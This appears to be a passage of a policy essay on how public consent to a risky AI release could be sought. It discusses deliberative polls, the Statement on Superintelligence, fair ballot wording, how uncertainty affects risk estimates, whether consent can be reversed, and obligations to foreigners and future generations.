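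John Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that opinion polls capture only a snapshot, and that views people have had time to consider are less likely to shift quickly. There is little evidence on whether this holds for AI risk. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, and polled them before and after. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's impact.

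The audience at the Harvard book talk became more worried after hearing mainly from a critic of AI. The two events covered different questions, and the Stanford researchers took much more care to be balanced. Still, discussion evidently doesn't always push people in the same direction, and the choice of speakers and briefing papers could change the outcome.

Two British citizens' juries in 2019 came closer to the trade-off in the example. Their 36 members spent five days considering whether an AI system's accuracy mattered more than its ability to explain its decisions. They favoured accuracy for medical uses, but gave explanations at least equal weight for recruitment and criminal justice. No published exercise appears to have given a representative group a stated chance of AI catastrophe and a stated benefit, and measured the group's views before and after discussion.

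### "Strong public buy-in"

Public consent became an explicit demand in AI politics in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the supporters also included the political strategist Steve Bannon.

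Both conditions have to hold, so public enthusiasm couldn't make up for missing evidence of safety. Similarly, under HSE's upper limit, a large benefit doesn't normally justify an intolerable risk. The Statement treats a world without superintelligence as the starting point and puts the burden on those who want to build it. But it doesn't define buy-in, so people could claim that a narrow referendum win, a two-thirds majority in several countries or a favourable assembly meets the condition.

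The institute's own American poll doesn't fill this gap. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Those people might accept or reject superintelligence once scientists did agree. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, used this result to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% would include anybody who was undecided.

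Some of the 2026 calls to slow down AI development came from AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing. Amodei's proposals could make a developer's risk estimates more credible, but none of them involves asking the public whether it accepts the remaining risk.

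### Putting the proposal to the public

Whoever drafts the ballot question has to choose what to compare the release with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists several comparisons that developers use, including human performance, a company's previous model and its competitors' models. It warns that total risk can rise gradually and unnoticed when companies keep measuring against one another. The ballot should therefore give the total risk as well as the risk the release adds.

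The question put to voters should also explain what would happen if they said no. Suppose engineers could make the system much safer in three years. Waiting would mean 15,000 more deaths from disease, but it would avoid a 3-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths. Some voters would prefer to go ahead now, some to wait and some never to release the system. A yes-or-no question would not separate the last two groups.

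The form of the benefit also affects the answer. People are more willing to weigh lives against lives than lives against profit, so a developer has a motive to describe any commercial product as a cure. A claim about 5,000 lives a year needs evidence as good as the evidence for the accident risk, and voters need to know who would get the treatments and at what price. A legal guarantee of access gives them more assurance than a forecast does. Many will doubt that there is any benefit. In the British survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the AI researchers.

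Even a slight doubt about the probability can outweigh the probability itself. Suppose a resident is 95% sure of the developer's 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. Her overall estimate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about six times the stated risk. She isn't being irrational, and a campaign that repeats the official figure won't help. The developer would do better to let outsiders whom she trusts examine the evidence and publish their own range. Where the likelihood of a serious harm is highly uncertain, HSE goes further and plans as if it will happen.

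Consent is less risky to give when people can withdraw it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is about personal data, notes that consent traditionally assumes people agree to something specific, can foresee the consequences and can reverse the decision. An AI release makes all three harder to satisfy. A company can switch off a system that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A right to reverse the decision also requires a named body with the power to stop the system, agreed grounds for doing so and a date for review, because without them the public is agreeing to whatever the system later becomes.

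Supporters and opponents of an AI system can each word an accurate question to favor the answer they want. Supporters could ask, "Do you support an AI system that will save 5,000 lives a year and has a 99.99% chance of avoiding a major accident?" Opponents could ask, "Should a company be allowed to run a risk of killing a million people?" A fairer question would state how many deaths the system would prevent, how many people an accident would kill, the chance of an accident each year and over ten years (about 1 in 1,000 in this example), who made the estimates, and what would happen if people said no.

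*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of public opinion research, warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. Organisers can check for the effect of framing by letting supporters and opponents each write an accurate version of the question, giving the versions to separate random groups and publishing every result. If a majority says yes to one version and no to the other, the organisers haven't found consent, whatever the average. They should also decide in advance what counts as a yes, and accept a no rather than redraft the question until people agree.

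### People abroad and people not yet born

Even a perfect referendum wouldn't bind people in other countries. If half of an accident's million victims would be foreigners, the voters have accepted a risk for people who had no say and may never receive the medicines. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI because of such dangers. If so, a government can't escape its duty to people abroad by showing that its own citizens voted yes.

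Giving every country a veto would bring back the problem of the individual veto, and a country could use it to extract money or hold back a competitor. An international agreement could instead set a maximum risk that any country may impose on the others, give exposed countries access to the benefits and the safety evidence, and let them demand a halt when the evidence changes. Countries could set a much stricter limit on the risk to foreigners than on the risk to their own residents, because foreigners gain less. This arrangement would meet more of Hansson's condition than a national vote could, though it wouldn't amount to consent from each foreigner.

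People not yet born can't consent to anything. HSE recognised in 1992 that a society can reduce its own risk by passing more of it to a later generation. Refusing the technology also affects future people, since it might have given them cures. Present voters can at least avoid choices that later generations can't undo. Future people keep some say over a release if a later government can end it, but nobody would be alive to reconsider a decision that led to extinction.
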